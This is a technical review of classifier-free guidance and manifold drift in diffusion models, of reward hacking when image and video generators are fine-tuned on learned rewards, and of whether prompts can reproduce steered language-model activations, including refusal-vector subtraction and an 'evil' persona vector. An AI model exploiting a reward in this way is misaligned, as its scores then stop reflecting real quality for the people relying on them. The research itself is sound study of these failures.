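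Zhao and Schwing cite several theoretical papers showing that CFG does not sample from the sharpened distribution usually used to justify a large guidance scale. That distribution is proportional to p(x)p(c|x)^w and favours images that a classifier would recognize with certainty. Adding noise to it gives a different score from the combination of conditional and unconditional scores that CFG follows at each noise level.

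### The visible damage

At high guidance scales, colours become too intense, textures look like plastic, and objects lose their structure. Images from the same prompt also become more alike. Esmati, Hyung and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance*, measured the decline on several open image generators. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, raising the scale from 7 to 15 increased average colour saturation from 0.515 to 0.644 and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 35.6 to 52.7. FID measures how much generated images differ from real ones in the features an image classifier extracts, so lower values are better.

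The guidance scale at which FID starts to rise depends on the model and the data. Zhao and Schwing trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, which contains tiny images in ten classes. The model's FID rose from 1.85 at w = 1 to 5.1 at w = 1.75 and 16.3 at w = 4. They attribute this to the classes overlapping little, so that the conditional model needs no extra guidance.

FID can rise even when the images stay on the data manifold. A generator that produced only one perfect photograph of each class would have a high FID, because the generated features would vary too little. To distinguish unrealistic images from a lack of variety, researchers also report precision, the share of generated images that fall close to real ones in feature space, and recall, the share of real images that fall close to generated ones.

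### CFG++: interpolation in place of extrapolation

Chung and colleagues blame the damage on CFG moving samples off the manifold. They start from DDIM, a common sampler in which each step has two parts. The sampler first removes all the predicted noise to estimate the clean image:

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t.

It then adds noise back at the next, slightly lower level:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂ + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε̂.

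CFG uses the guided prediction ε_w for ε̂ in both formulas. CFG++ changes two things. It computes the clean estimate with a scale λ between 0 and 1, which gives

x̂_λ = (1 − λ)x̂_∅ + λx̂_c,

a point on the line segment between the unconditional and conditional estimates. It then adds back the unconditional noise ε_∅ instead of the guided noise. Neither change requires extra computation.

The geometric argument assumes that the manifold of clean images is piecewise linear. If both estimates lie on the same flat piece, so does every point between them, while a point far beyond them may be past the edge of that piece. This assumption is strong, because on a curved manifold even the straight segment between two points leaves the surface. The estimate x̂ is also an average over all the clean images that could have produced x_t, so early in generation it is a blur rather than a natural image.

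For a fair comparison, the researchers paired each λ with the CFG scale that gave the most similar images from the same starting noise. They generated 10,000 images with Stable Diffusion v1.5, using 50 sampling steps for each. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| CFG scale w | CFG++ scale λ | FID with CFG | FID with CFG++ | CLIP score with CFG | CLIP score with CFG++ |
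|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 13.84 | 12.75 | 0.298 | 0.303 |
| 5.0 | 0.4 | 15.08 | 14.95 | 0.310 | 0.310 |
| 7.5 | 0.6 | 17.71 | 17.47 | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| 9.0 | 0.8 | 20.01 | 19.34 | 0.312 | 0.313 |
| 12.5 | 1.0 | 21.23 | 20.88 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

CFG++ has a lower FID than CFG at every scale, but its FID still rises by about 8 points from the weakest setting to the strongest, as much as CFG's does. If extrapolation of the clean estimate caused most of the rise, CFG++ should have prevented most of it.

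A closer look at the algorithm suggests why it did not. Chung and colleagues note that ordinary CFG has the same effect as CFG++ if its scale changes from step to step. Let r_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t be the ratio of noise to signal. The equivalent CFG scale is then

w_t = λ · r_t / (r_t − r_{t−1}).

A step that lowers the ratio by 8% corresponds to a CFG scale of 12.5λ, close to the pairs in the table. At λ = 1 the equivalent scale stays above 1 until the last step, so each earlier step as a whole still extrapolates, even though the clean estimate interpolates. The real difference from CFG is how the strength of guidance varies over time. The formula also suggests why λ = 1 matched a CFG scale of only about 5 with a different, 20-step sampler. With fewer steps, each one removes more noise, so the equivalent scale is lower.

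CFG++ has clearer benefits elsewhere. To edit a real photograph, one can run the sampler backwards to find the noise that would regenerate it. Each step requires an approximation, and CFG multiplies part of the error by w, whereas CFG++ multiplies it by the much smaller λ. Reconstructions with CFG++ stayed faithful at every scale tested. When Chung's team used text prompts to help restore photographs of faces, CFG++ lowered FID from 91.9 to 65.7 for motion blur but was slightly worse than CFG at filling in missing areas. With SDXL-Lightning, a model that generates an image in a few steps, FID hardly changed (59.7 against 59.2), but a learned measure of human preference rose from 0.78 to 0.97.

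### Which part of the push points off the manifold

Later methods keep CFG's extrapolation but try to remove the harmful part. To do this, they estimate the manifold's orientation near the current sample from the scores the model already computes. When a noisy sample is very close to the data, the score points almost straight back at the manifold, so it indicates a normal direction, which is perpendicular to the surface, while tangential directions run along it.

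Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025) assume in *TCFG* that a similar surface exists at every noise level. They collected 17,000 scores per level from Stable Diffusion v1.5 and decomposed them into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the scores each one explains. A few leading directions dominated at every level, and these were more similar with and without a prompt than the remaining directions were. They interpreted the leading directions as normal to the manifold and the others as tangential, but acknowledge that they have no proof that manifolds exist at intermediate noise levels.

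Tangential damping finds the direction v₁ that best fits the unconditional score s_∅ and the conditional score s_c together. It removes the part of s_∅ that is not along v₁, treating it as misaligned tangential movement, and applies the CFG formula to the result. With MS-COCO captions, FID fell from 13.26 to 13.12 on Stable Diffusion v1.5, from 13.36 to 12.65 on SDXL and from 16.66 to 13.74 on Stable Diffusion 3, while CLIP scores did not change.

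Part of this gain may come from weaker guidance. If s_∅ and s_c have the same length and form an acute angle, v₁ lies exactly halfway between them, and the part of s_∅ that remains is (s_∅ + s_c)/2. Substituting this into the CFG formula gives

s_∅ + ((w + 1)/2)(s_c − s_∅),

which is ordinary CFG at a lower scale. A nominal 7.5 becomes 4.25. Real scores differ in length, so the equivalence is only approximate. Kwon and colleagues also plotted FID against CLIP score for SDXL and report an improvement as the scale varies. A lower scale alone would only move the model along its existing curve, so that result suggests an additional effect.

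Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Optimal Guidance*, illustrate their approach with a toy dataset in which the points form a spiral. CFG moves samples straight across the gaps between the spiral's arms, far from any data. Projecting the push onto the spiral keeps samples close to it but slows their progress. Manifold-Optimal Guidance (MOG) stays close and progresses faster. It chooses the update u that minimizes

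½ uᵀMu − β u·(s_c − s_∅),

where the matrix M sets the cost of moving in each direction and β sets the strength. The solution is u = βM⁻¹(s_c − s_∅), and the sampler follows s_∅ + u. With M equal to the identity matrix, this is CFG.

On real models, MOG treats the unconditional score as the normal direction and penalizes movement along it ten times as heavily, which divides that component of the push by ten and leaves the rest unchanged. A variant, Auto-MOG, also sets β at each step so the push stays in proportion to the unconditional score.

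On DiT-XL/2, a model that generates images by class, Auto-MOG lowered FID from 19.1 to 8.8 at a guidance scale of 4. On SDXL at a scale of 15, FID fell only from 22.3 to 21.6, but saturation dropped from 0.28 to 0.17. Choosing a better scale also gives much of the benefit seen at high scales. In a smaller SDXL test with 3,000 images, CFG had an FID of 26.3 at a scale of 15 and 25.9 at 7.5, compared with 25.1 for Auto-MOG.

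When Jia's team also increased the penalty on movement along the unconditional score from a factor of 10 to 50, FID rose from 25.8 to 26.5 and the CLIP score fell from 34.4 to 32.1, which was worse than with no penalty. They conclude that too large a penalty constrains the sample too much. The component along the unconditional score probably also carries information about the prompt, because removing more of it should not have hurt the results if it only pushed samples off the manifold.

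Tangential damping and MOG both treat the score as normal to the manifold, but they make nearly opposite corrections. Tangential damping removes the tangential part of the unconditional score, while MOG preserves tangential movement and suppresses movement along the score. Both lower FID, so a lower FID cannot confirm either account of the geometry. Both also estimate the normal from one direction per sample. A latent image in Stable Diffusion v1.5 has 16,384 coordinates, so if the manifold has far fewer dimensions, it has thousands of normal directions that neither correction uses.

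### Detecting drift from the apparent noise level

Park, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Alignment Guidance*, use a different signal. A strong push can leave a sample with the wrong amount of noise for its step. They train a small network to predict the step t from a noisy image and add its gradient, ∇log p(t|x), to the score. Written out for a target step i, this gradient is

Σ_k [p_k(x)/p_tot(x)] · (∇log p_i(x) − ∇log p_k(x)),

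where p_k is the density of noisy data at step k and p_tot is the sum of these densities. It pulls the sample towards data with the right amount of noise and away from steps it resembles more closely. This is classifier guidance with the noise level as the class.

The same network measures drift with the Time-Gap, the average difference between the predicted step and the actual one. When Park's team deliberately added noise during generation, the Time-Gap was 104 and FID was 194. With their correction at a strength of 1, these fell to 42 and 121. At a strength of 2, the Time-Gap fell to 39, but FID rose to 133. The correction optimizes the same network that measures the drift, so the higher FID at strength 2 is another case of over-optimization.

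The correction helps most when an external classifier or property predictor steers a model that was not trained for the task. On CIFAR-10, raising the strength of such guidance from 1 to 5 increased FID from 217 to 385 and reduced the share of images in the requested class from 57.5% to 29.4%. With the correction, the same increase in strength reduced that share from 63.2% to 41.0%. The correction also helped with molecules, whose stability is easier to check than an image's realism. When a molecular diffusion model was guided towards a target polarizability, a measure of how easily an electric field distorts a molecule, the correction raised the share of stable molecules from 28.4% to 96.4%.

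### Guidance as a push away from decision boundaries

Zhao and Schwing propose that guidance works by moving samples away from a classifier's decision boundary, into regions where the class is unambiguous. The boundary is the region where the classifier cannot distinguish two classes. Examples of different classes lie close together there, and a generator has difficulty learning which features belong to which prompt. This explanation does not assume that guidance moves samples off the manifold.

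One test used one-dimensional data with two narrow clusters, at −1 and 1. The unconditional model and the starting noise stayed the same while the classifier and the guidance scale varied. Different classifiers sent samples along entirely different paths, and larger scales bent the paths further from the boundary at 0. Classifier-free guidance bent them in the same way. Bad images can therefore come from a poor classifier, as the fooling images did, even when the diffusion model is good.

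The paper also questions the formula behind classifier guidance, because a conditional model gave different results from an unconditional model plus a classifier, even at w = 1. The differences are more likely to come from imperfect training and approximations in sampling than from the formula. Standard diffusion adds noise without regard to the class, so by Bayes' rule the two approaches would be exactly equal at w = 1 if every component were perfect.

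*Saddle-Free Guidance* (Yeats, Hannan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that generators are inaccurate in the regions between clusters. The team trained diffusion transformers on 16 equally spaced clusters in 256 dimensions, where the true score is known. At most noise levels, the models' error was larger halfway between two clusters than at points far outside all of them. The largest model's error was a tenth of the smallest model's inside the clusters and a third at the outlying points, but it was only 1.3 times lower at the halfway points. An unguided sample can get stuck between clusters and end as a mixture of two kinds of image. Yeats and colleagues therefore consider guidance necessary for staying on the manifold, and they list CFG among the methods that achieve this.

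These findings are compatible with the view that strong guidance moves samples off the manifold, because guidance may bring samples closer to the data at moderate scales and move them away at higher ones. Zhao and Schwing trained a model on a branching two-dimensional pattern and measured the average distance from generated points to the nearest real ones. As the CFG scale rose from 1 to 2, the distance fell from 5.95 to 5.31 for the first class and from 12.4 to 6.09 for the second (in units of 10⁻⁵). At a scale of 4, it rose to 11.7 for the first class and 6.51 for the second.

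### How much of this is measurement

That experiment and the spiral measure distance directly, but both use toy data whose shape is known. For real images, researchers rely on indirect evidence and do not always mean the same thing by "the manifold".

Esmati and colleagues define it through the densities that the model's own flow produces over time. Adding a guidance field g to the flow leaves these densities p unchanged only if

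∇·g + g·∇log p = 0.

The first term, the divergence, measures how far g spreads nearby samples apart or draws them together. The second measures how g moves samples towards denser or sparser regions. Esmati's team estimated that, in large image models, the divergence of g was small compared with that of the model's own flow for most of the process, then rose sharply in the last few steps. These estimates come from real models, but they don't measure how far samples are from the data. Any guidance that makes good images more common also changes the density, and the team acknowledges that guidance satisfying the equation would give little control.

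The method weakens guidance towards the end of sampling and reduces the component of guidance along the score. In an ablation, reducing that component lowered FID from 32.6 to 31.4, and weakening guidance over time lowered it further to 29.3. As with CFG++, the timing of guidance seems to matter at least as much as its direction.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection*, use the word for something else again, namely the set of points where the model predicts the same velocity with and without the prompt. They show that the squared error of the guided velocity is a fixed part plus

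(w* − w)² · ‖v_c − v_∅‖²,

where v_c and v_∅ are the two predictions and w* is the best scale at that point. A wrong scale therefore does more harm where the predictions differ more, and moving the sample to where they agree reduces the harm. This explains why CFG is sensitive to its scale without saying whether the sample resembles real images. If the conditional prediction were perfect, w* would be 1, and any larger scale would only add error.

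Precision is the closest thing to a standard test for whether real-image models leave the manifold, and Esmati's team uses it as an indicator of this. By that test, the results of Jia and colleagues give little support to the off-manifold explanation. Across the six models in their main comparison, Auto-MOG changed precision by −0.01 to +0.03 relative to CFG, but raised recall by 0.05 to 0.23. On DiT-XL/2, where FID fell by more than half, precision was 0.92 with CFG and 0.91 with Auto-MOG, while recall rose from 0.35 to 0.58. Most of that improvement in FID probably came from restoring diversity, since precision was already as high with CFG. But precision depends on the features of a trained network, which may respond weakly to excess colour or an artificial texture. SDXL's precision was almost the same with both methods (0.62 and 0.64), even though its CFG images were much more saturated.

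## Image and video models trained on a learned reward

Guidance changes one sample at a time and leaves the generator as it was. A developer can also use a learned scorer to train the generator, which changes its weights and therefore everything it produces afterwards. This is not a search through latent space, but the same difficulty can arise, because the reward R still depends on a continuous output z that nothing in the reward ties to the data. By the chain rule, the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights θ is

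(∂R/∂z) · (∂z/∂θ).

The first factor is the same kind of gradient that a latent search follows, and it has the same arbitrary components off the data manifold. Training on a reward also changes the denoising network, which pulls guided samples towards natural images, and so weakens that safeguard.

Some methods follow this gradient directly. Others generate several outputs and make the higher-scoring ones more likely, or learn from pairs of outputs in which one scored better. Researchers in this field usually call over-optimization "reward hacking".

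### Manifold drift

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, argue that learning from preference pairs tends to push a flow-matching model off its manifold. They define M₀ as the set of outputs the pretrained model can generate. Manifold drift occurs when the model, after further training, generates outputs outside M₀. M₀ stands in for the data manifold and matches it only if pretraining was perfect.

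Their main theorem concerns a single gradient step. The pretrained model maps a given noise vector to a point on M₀, and after the step it maps the same noise to a slightly different point. If this displacement has, to first order, a nonzero component perpendicular to M₀, the new point lies outside M₀ for every sufficiently small learning rate. This is because the perpendicular component shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, while a smooth surface curves away from its tangent plane only in proportion to the square of the distance from the original point, which is too little to reach the new point.

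The theorem holds for any loss, so it is weak evidence against a particular one. Its condition is a nonzero perpendicular component, and in a space of thousands of dimensions that component would be exactly zero only by coincidence. Further training on real photographs would therefore almost always meet the condition too. The definition is also too strict to apply literally. A smooth velocity field can stretch and bend space but cannot flatten it, and Gaussian noise can fall anywhere, so a real network's outputs can in principle fall anywhere too. In practice, drift has to mean that outputs move to low-density states, which the pretrained model rarely produces.

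A more specific argument concerns the loss in FlowDPO, a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) for flow models. It trains on pairs of a preferred output, the winner, and a rejected one, the loser. Let ℓ be the squared error of the predicted velocity,

ℓ = ‖v(z_t, t) − (ε − z₀)‖²,

and let Δ_w and Δ_l be the changes in this error since pretraining, for the winner and the loser. FlowDPO minimizes

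−log σ(−β(Δ_w − Δ_l)),

where σ is the logistic function and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The loss falls if the winner's error falls or the loser's error rises. The winner's error cannot go below zero, but the loser's can rise without limit. Lowering an error teaches the network to predict a particular velocity. Raising one only teaches it to avoid a velocity, and most of the alternatives lead away from the data.

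*Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang et al., 2025) reports this effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with the equivalent loss for diffusion models. As the gap between preferred images (winners) and rejected ones (losers) widened, the model's denoising error rose on both. This result supports the explanation more directly than the theorem does. The paper's remedy limits the weight of the loser's gradient g_l to ‖g_w‖²/(g_w·g_l) when g_w·g_l is positive, where g_w is the winner's gradient. To first order, this stops the winner's error from rising. *PrefPI* (2026) describes the same weakness and caps the loser's contribution instead.

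### ThermoDPO: an anchor on the winner

Han and colleagues propose ThermoDPO, which adds the winner's own error to the loss. The version they use in experiments minimizes

τ · log(1 + exp((Δ_w − Δ_l)/τ) + exp((1 − t)²ℓ_w/τ)),

where ℓ_w is the model's current error on the winner and the temperature τ is t/β. At low temperatures, this expression is close to the largest of three numbers: zero, the preference gap Δ_w − Δ_l, and the weighted error (1 − t)²ℓ_w. Pushing the loser further away reduces only the preference gap. Once that is small, the loss can fall further only if the model reconstructs the winner better. The factor (1 − t)² makes the anchor strongest near the end of generation, where t approaches 0.

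Han and colleagues prove that an earlier form of the loss is at least as large as the squared distance between the data manifold and the model's one-step reconstruction of a noisy winner. A small loss therefore keeps these reconstructions near the data, but it does not guarantee anything about outputs the model generates from fresh noise.

The researchers first tested ThermoDPO on a curved surface in three dimensions, with two bumps as the preferred regions and a dip between them as the rejected one. A generated point counted as on the surface if its height was within 0.15 of the correct value. The combined score averages the share of points on the surface and the share that are both on the surface and in a preferred region. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains only on the winning samples.

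| Method | In a preferred region | On the surface | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0% | 0 |
| FlowDPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% | 0.629 |
| FlowDPO, β = 1, with RFT | 91.7% | 88.5% | 0.857 |
| RFT alone | 93.6% | 88.3% | 0.858 |
| ThermoDPO, β = 1 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 0.899 |
| RFT alone, ten times as many steps | 97.5% | 96.5% | 0.954 |

With a small β, FlowDPO moved nearly all its points to the correct horizontal position but the wrong height. Since the true surface is known, this is clear evidence that a preference loss can take a model off its manifold. The safeguard from *Diffusion-SDPO* helped only partly, keeping 21.6% of points on the surface at β = 1. Training on winners alone did as well as FlowDPO combined with RFT, and with more steps it scored higher than ThermoDPO, so the losers added little to what the winners provided on this task.

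The image experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The researchers generated 64 images for each of 1,000 prompts, scored them with a text-recognition program to check whether the requested lettering was correct, and kept one winner and one loser per prompt. The table gives the results at a guidance scale of 4.5. GenEval measures whether the requested objects are present, and HPSv3 and UniReward are learned measures of overall quality. "KL" marks a penalty for departing from the pretrained model's predictions.

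| Model | Text accuracy | GenEval | HPSv3 | UniReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| RFT | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| FlowDPO with RFT | 0.88 | 0.64 | 8.85 | 3.10 |
| FlowDPO with KL | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

FlowDPO improved text accuracy but worsened the other three measures. ThermoDPO raised text accuracy by 47.5% and the average of the four measures by 16.0%, the largest average gain, but much of that gain comes from text accuracy, the quantity the models were trained on. On the other three measures alone, the average gain is 5.5% for ThermoDPO and 9.0% for RFT. One of the researchers also compared images for 30 prompts and generally preferred ThermoDPO's visual quality, but this is weak evidence because the researcher was the only judge and had a stake in the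 outcome. None of these measures gives an image's distance from the manifold, so drift in the real model can only be inferred from lower quality.

### Which rewards register the damage

Han's team trained on text accuracy because it makes the problem easy to see. They call this reward "manifold-unaware" because the program scores only the lettering in a picture. Their example of a "manifold-aware" reward is PickScore, which predicts people's preferences between whole images. They accept that a model trained on PickScore may also drift, but they expect its images to keep their visual quality, which would make the drift hard to see.

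The researchers did not train a model on PickScore, and their results raise doubts about the distinction. FlowDPO with RFT scored higher than the pretrained model on HPSv3, which also models preferences between whole images, even though they found its images noticeably degraded.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro-1B on four rewards: HPS (an earlier relative of HPSv3), an object detector, a model that judges whether an image matches its prompt, and a combination of HPS and the detector. Bent rackets, duplicated limbs and merged bodies appeared under all four. They then collected 202 pairs of images, each pairing an image that had such artifacts with one that didn't. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, hardly better than chance, and an aesthetic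 scorer did so in only 42%. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

The two kinds of reward therefore fail differently, but a preference reward that scores whole images does not prevent structural damage. Janus-Pro builds an image from discrete tokens, so this failure can also occur without a continuous flow. Hong's team reduced the damage by adding a reward that penalizes artifacts, which scored the clean image higher in 80% of pairs. When they trained with HPS, adding this reward raised a separate measure of realism from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

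Some over-optimized images have no visible damage. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), the prompt describes a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, and a model trained on HPSv3 adds an unrequested person but still gets a high score. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports unrequested people and a drift towards anime style late in training. PickScore, used there as an independent check, stopped rising or fell. These images can look natural, so a model can exploit the reward without leaving the data manifold.

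The formula behind DPO shows why staying on the manifold is not enough. In theory, the best model under a KL penalty has the distribution

p*(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β),

where p_ref is the pretrained model's distribution. It gives no probability to anything the pretrained model cannot generate, and Han's team cites this as the reason that drift is a mistake. But *GARDO* (2025) points out that if the pretrained model generates two images equally often, the reward alone decides between them. If the reward prefers the worse image, so does the trained model, even with perfect optimization.

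Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, instead blame the way many methods assign the final image's reward to every denoising step, although early steps are mostly noise and late ones can change only details. They argue that this encourages shortcuts, so they apply the preference reward only in the middle stage. At the same aesthetic score, their method kept higher fidelity and variety than others.

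### Reward models that score latents

Most video reward models score finished frames. To train on one, the generator has to run almost to the end and a VAE has to decode every frame, which often exhausts memory. A latent reward model scores the noisy latent directly. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) built one from the first eight blocks of a video generator and a small network that outputs the score. Its accuracy on motion quality was 85.5%, versus 78.8% for a reward model that scores frames, and it made training at least 1.4 times faster.

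Su, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *CORE* that a generator can exploit a latent reward model very quickly. They trained Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, an open video generator, against a frozen reward model with no other constraint, and the reward approached its maximum within about 20 updates. The decoded videos blurred by step 15, showed grid-like artifacts by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100.

The damage was subtler when the team also kept training the generator on real videos. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while dynamic degree, the percentage of test videos with substantial motion, fell from 68.06 to 27.78. An image quality score fell from 67.91 to 64.23. The subject became more consistent from frame to frame because the videos moved less. A still video can look natural, so the loss of motion alone does not show that the model has left the manifold.

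The reward model's scores give stronger evidence of a mismatch. At a fixed noise level, the average score of generated latents rose from 0.666 before training to 0.781, while that of real latents stayed near 0.55, so the gap roughly doubled. Generated latents also clustered together in the reward model's feature space, where almost none of their nearest neighbours were real. Su's team concludes that the generator had moved to a region where the reward model had no training examples. The initial gap suggests that the reward model already scored generated latents unreliably, and that optimization could exploit this error.

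Two of the paper's tables show the videos getting worse under the fixed reward, but the tables differ on what got worse. One shows a loss of motion by step 500, with a dynamic degree of 54.17 and an image quality of 67.07. The other shows a loss of image quality by the same step, with a dynamic degree of 67.06 and an image quality of 60.01.

A frozen latent reward does not always suppress motion. Mi and colleagues alternated reward training with training on real videos and report that dynamic degree rose by up to 56 points. Their reward model learned from human ratings of motion quality, which may explain part of the difference, because making a video nearly still would raise such a score less.

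### Updating the reward model during training

The method of Su and colleagues, CoRe, retrains the scoring part of the reward model as the generator changes. For every generator update, the reward model takes ten steps on fresh samples. With s_gen, s₊ and s₋ as its scores for a generated video, a good real video and a poor real video, it minimizes

softplus(s_gen − s₊) + 0.5 · softplus(s₋ − s₊),

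where softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ). The first term supplies training examples wherever the generator has moved. On its own, it would only teach the model to distinguish real videos from generated ones, perhaps by details that no viewer would notice. The second term makes the model rank real videos by quality as well.

Even with a retrained reward model, dynamic degree rose to 89.67 and then fell to 19.44 by step 750 when the generator was trained towards a fixed high score. CoRe therefore has the generator minimize max(0, s_real − s_gen), which is zero once the generated video scores as high as a real one for the same prompt. A second term moves the generated video's features closer to those of the real video, and a third continues ordinary training on real data. In tests from the same starting point, dynamic degree was 69.4 with the real video's score as the target and 56.9 with the fixed target.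 Adding the feature term raised it by another 12 to 15 points.

At step 600 in the main comparison, CoRe's dynamic degree was 86.72, against 68.06 for the pretrained model, and its overall score on the VBench benchmark had risen from 83.96 to 84.92. Image quality remained below the pretrained model's 67.91, at 64.40 in that comparison and about 61 in two further runs. Subject consistency fell from 96.35 to 92.89. The run with the fixed target had seemed stable at step 400 but collapsed by step 750, so 600 steps are too few to show that CoRe is stable in the long term.

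Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, also limit how far the generator pursues the reward, but keep the reward model frozen. They replace the reward R with

−η · softplus((T − R)/η),

where T is the 75th percentile of the scores of real examples and η sets how gradually the reward levels off. Well below T, the generator gains almost as much from a higher score as before, and well above it, almost nothing. In a larger version of Wan2.1 trained to produce anime, the bound gave up little of the target style and raised a general quality score from 3.91 to 4.00. It hardly protected motion. Dynamic degree, here on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.21 to 0.12 without the bound and to 0.145 with it.

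### When leaving the manifold is an improvement

Han's team defines manifold drift as a departure from what the pretrained model generates. If that model is poor, drift may bring its outputs closer to real data. The researchers concede this, but reply that DPO was meant to shift probability among outputs the model can already produce. Their reply concerns the method's purpose and does not show that the new outputs are worse. *RealDPO* (2025) deliberately uses real videos as the preferred examples, which sets a target beyond the model's own samples.

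Han and colleagues' results support the objection. They also trained FLUX.2-klein, another image generator, on text accuracy and tested it with and without guidance. Without guidance, the pretrained model is very weak, and FlowDPO raised its HPSv3 score from 0.65 to 6.70 and its GenEval score from 0.30 to 0.54. With guidance, the same training lowered HPSv3 from 9.07 to 7.88 and GenEval from 0.73 to 0.66. Stable Diffusion 3.5 shows part of the same pattern, since at a guidance scale of 2, FlowDPO raised HPSv3 from 5.38 to 7.18, although GenEval fell slightly. Whether the change in weights counts as damage therefore depends on how good the model was before training under the same sampling settings.

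This complicates the usual remedy, a KL penalty. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) notes that such penalties often tie the model to its pretrained version without guidance, which pulls it back towards poor images. Its method uses the guided version as the reference instead. In experiments in *iADD* (2026), a KL penalty made the model more resistant to reward hacking, but the penalized model did not match the reward and diversity of the paper's own method, which has no such penalty.

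Anchoring a model to real data, as CoRe does, avoids tying it to its own weaknesses but can pass on the weaknesses of the data. Among CoRe's videos without motion, image quality fell from 70.4 to 66.2. Su's team suggests that the generator was adopting the look of its training videos, which were only 480p.

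## Whether any prompt can produce a steered activation

Mishra and colleagues prove that when a language model is steered, there is almost never a prompt that would produce exactly the same activation. They conclude that steering a model into some behaviour is not evidence that a user could get that behaviour by prompting. However, an exact match is a very strict standard, which limits what the result can support.

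### Different prompts give different activations

The proof builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which shows that a transformer almost surely gives different prompts different activations at the last token. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random weights at the start of training.

To see why, fix two prompts s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the last-token activation for s in a model with weights θ. The two activations coincide exactly when

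h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

is zero. A transformer combines sums, products, exponentials and similar operations, which makes h a real-analytic function, one that equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. It is therefore enough to find a single setting of the weights at which the two prompts differ. One can construct it by having an attention head copy the first token on which the prompts disagree to the last position. Random initial weights then miss the set of coincidences with probability one. Training preserves this property, because a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights but flattens it almost nowhere.

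Nikolaou's team also looked for different prompts that produce the same activation. They compared about 5 billion pairs and found no matches. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest activations were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

Since no two prompts share an activation, one can recover a prompt from its activations. The team's algorithm, SipIt, uses the activations at every position in one layer. The first activation depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces that activation. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in 28 seconds on average. SipIt still returns the original prompt if the error in each activation is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate activations.

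### Three theorems about steering

Mishra's team first considers a random steering vector v. For any two prompts and any positions in them, the probability that the steered activation of one equals the natural activation of the other is zero. In simplified form, the proof uses the function

g(θ, v) = ‖r(s′; θ) − r(s; θ) − v‖².

This function is real-analytic in θ and v jointly, and at v = 0 it reduces to h, which is not identically zero. A more direct counting argument gives the same answer. Prompts produce only countably many points, so a random displacement almost surely misses them all.

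In practice v is usually the difference between the mean activations on two sets of prompts, D₊ and D₋, computed with the same weights as the activations it modifies. Adding such a vector could produce exactly a natural activation. If D₊ contained only the prompt s′ and D₋ only the prompt s, then v would be r(s′; θ) − r(s; θ), and adding it to r(s; θ) would give r(s′; θ). The second theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each set, with some variety in their lengths and tokens. Since v is also a real-analytic function of the weights, the proof again needs only one setting of the weights where the steered and natural activations differ.

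The proof constructs these settings using position vectors added to the token embeddings. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in the experiments instead encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention layers, so the proof as written does not quite cover them. The conclusion is still very plausible, because a match would require thousands of continuous numbers to coincide.

By the third theorem, if a vector is chosen to make a steered activation match another prompt's natural activation at one position, the two activations almost surely differ at the next position. Steering adds the same vector at every position, so a second match would require the two prompts' natural activations to differ by exactly that vector again.

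### Inverting steered activations

Mishra's team tested these results with SipIt on Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B, all small chat models. They subtracted a refusal vector in one experiment and added a vector for an "evil" persona in the other, using ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the prompts exactly from their natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. The Llama model with 4-bit weights gave the same result.

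The researchers then took the nearest token at each position, however far away it was. This usually reproduced the original prompt exactly, and otherwise only a few tokens differed. The models gave their unsteered answers to the reconstructed prompts. Even at high steering strengths, the nearest tokens stayed close to the original prompt. The researchers interpret this as a sign that steering causes unnatural shifts that no other prompt can reproduce.

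Simple geometry offers another explanation. If steering adds the vector at a single layer, the layers below it are unaffected. At that layer, each token of the prompt then has the activation h + αv, where h is its natural activation. Let h′ be the activation that a different token would give at the same position. The steered state is closer to h than to h′ whenever

αv·(h′ − h) < ½‖h′ − h‖².

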